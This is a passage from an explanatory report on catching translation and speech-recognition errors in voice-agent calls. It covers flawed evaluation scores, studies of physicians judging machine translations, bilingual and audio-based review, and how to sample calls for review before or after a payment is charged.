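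The human scores also have problems. The third annotator's retail scores are identical for all three versions of the agent, so they provide no independent check on differences between versions. Some scores for the confirmation measures are above 100 per cent, which is impossible for a share. The judges made a similar error in counting recovery turns. GPT-4.1's telecoms average was 0.4, although recovering from an error takes at least one turn by definition.

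### Help for staff who read only one language

Most experiments ask people to check a translation from their own language before it goes to someone else, as when an English-speaking agent checks a Spanish message to Núria.

In 2023, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues tested two ways to help doctors judge machine translations they could not read, in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They showed 28 sentences from real hospital discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient. Then 30 of them saw a quality estimation program's rating, and the other 35 saw a back-translation into English.

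The main score went up for correct decisions and down for wrong ones, in proportion to the doctor's confidence. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation and hardly changed with back-translation (from 7.9 to 8.6). But doctors were much better at catching dangerous errors with back-translation. When the doses of two antibiotics were mistranslated, 94 per cent of doctors with a back-translation made the right decision, compared with 53 per cent of those with a quality rating. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91 and 37 per cent.

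This is partly because the ratings were too favourable. Bilingual doctors judged that nine of the 28 translations could cause moderate to life-threatening harm. The program rated two of these nine as consistent with the original and five others as keeping most of its meaning. A doctor who trusted these ratings would have approved most of the dangerous translations.

Which kind of help is better overall depends on how many translations are bad. In this experiment, the bilingual doctors considered 13 of the 28 translations inadequate. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found potentially harmful errors in only 2 per cent of Spanish sentences and 8 per cent of Chinese ones. Quality estimation helped doctors more with good translations, while back-translation helped more with bad ones. Where nearly all translations are good, back-translation may therefore cause more unnecessary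 delays than it did in the experiment. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of help, but no group in their experiment had both.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to which kind of help works. In the later experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants rated a language model's explanations as helpful as the table of questions and answers (4.39 out of 5). Yet they changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13 per cent of cases with the explanations, compared with 8 per cent with the table.

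None of this shows how to help an agent check the English version of Núria's words. A back-translation would turn the English back into Spanish, which the agent can't read. Ki and colleagues say that people who read only the translation would need different kinds of help. An explanation in their own language could still work, but the question table would need changes. These aids still need to be tested with such readers.

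### Bilingual reviewers and recordings

Bilingual reviewers can compare the transcript with the translation, but they don't always agree on how serious an error is. When Ki and colleagues prepared their experiment, five bilingual annotators judged whether 40 translations were safe to share. Their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers therefore used only 20 translations on which agreement was high. A company's reviewers also have to judge the unclear cases, so the company should define a serious error in concrete terms, such as a wrong amount or a charge without permission.

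To find the misheard amount, the reviewer has to listen to the recording, and seeing the transcript first may affect what they hear. In the advertising study, listeners reported faults in 43 of the 208 lines when they heard the audio alone, and in 54 after they saw the script and a program's verdict. The text may have helped them notice real faults they had missed, or led them to hear faults that weren't there. A company can separate the two effects by having reviewers write down the amount they hear before they see the transcript.

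A language model that accepts audio isn't yet a reliable substitute for such a listener. In the same study, adding the audio to an automatic recheck of suspected faults reduced the number it caught from 44 of the 54 to 38. Companies nonetheless use these models to judge calls. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes two that a company was already using to rate calls on eight qualities. The company had first compared them informally with single raters on small samples.

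### Choosing which calls to review

Reviewing every call at Sprinklr's pace would take most companies far too long. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls contain a serious error, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the calls they see, and they have time for 100 calls. They can pick these calls at random or use a flag, such as disagreement between two recognisers. In the earlier example, this flag marked 100 calls, which contained 60 per cent of the errors.

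| How the company picks 100 calls | Errors in those calls | Errors the reviewers catch | Review time | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 5 | About 4 | 40–60 hours | 10–15 hours |
| By the flag | 30 | 24 | 40–60 hours | 1.7–2.5 hours |

The flag makes the reviewers six times as productive. They still miss 26 of the 50 errors, 20 in unflagged calls and six in calls they reviewed.

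Random review is useful for estimating how common errors are. Finding four errors in 100 calls suggests a rate of about 5 per cent, once the company allows for the errors its reviewers miss, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 per cent. The flagged calls can't be used for this estimate because they aren't typical. If both recognisers mishear callers with a certain accent in the same way, those calls will never be flagged, and the company may conclude that these customers have no problems.

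A company can therefore review flagged calls and add a random sample of the others. *When Text Misleads* (2026), a collection of dialogues in which the voice changes the meaning of the words, checked its data this way. People reviewed the 230 cases on which a text model and audio-based systems disagreed, and a random sample of 120 cases in which text and speech supported the same answer.

### Before or after the charge

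Sprinklr's 24 to 36 minutes per case are acceptable for a review the next day, but not while Núria waits on the line. A review before the charge has to be much narrower. A Spanish-speaking employee could listen to the few seconds around the amount and check how much the caller said and whether she agreed to pay it. If each check took one minute, the 100 flagged calls would take less than two hours. At the same 80 per cent success rate, the company would prevent 24 wrong charges and briefly delay 70 payments with the right amount. For most of these calls, reading the amount back to the caller would be quicker if she is still on the line.

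A review after the charge is too late to prevent it. Such reviews are better suited to finding repeated errors, such as a surname that the recogniser always misspells or a Spanish phrase that the translator keeps turning into a statement. The company can also use them to test its earlier checks, by counting the wrong charges that those checks missed.
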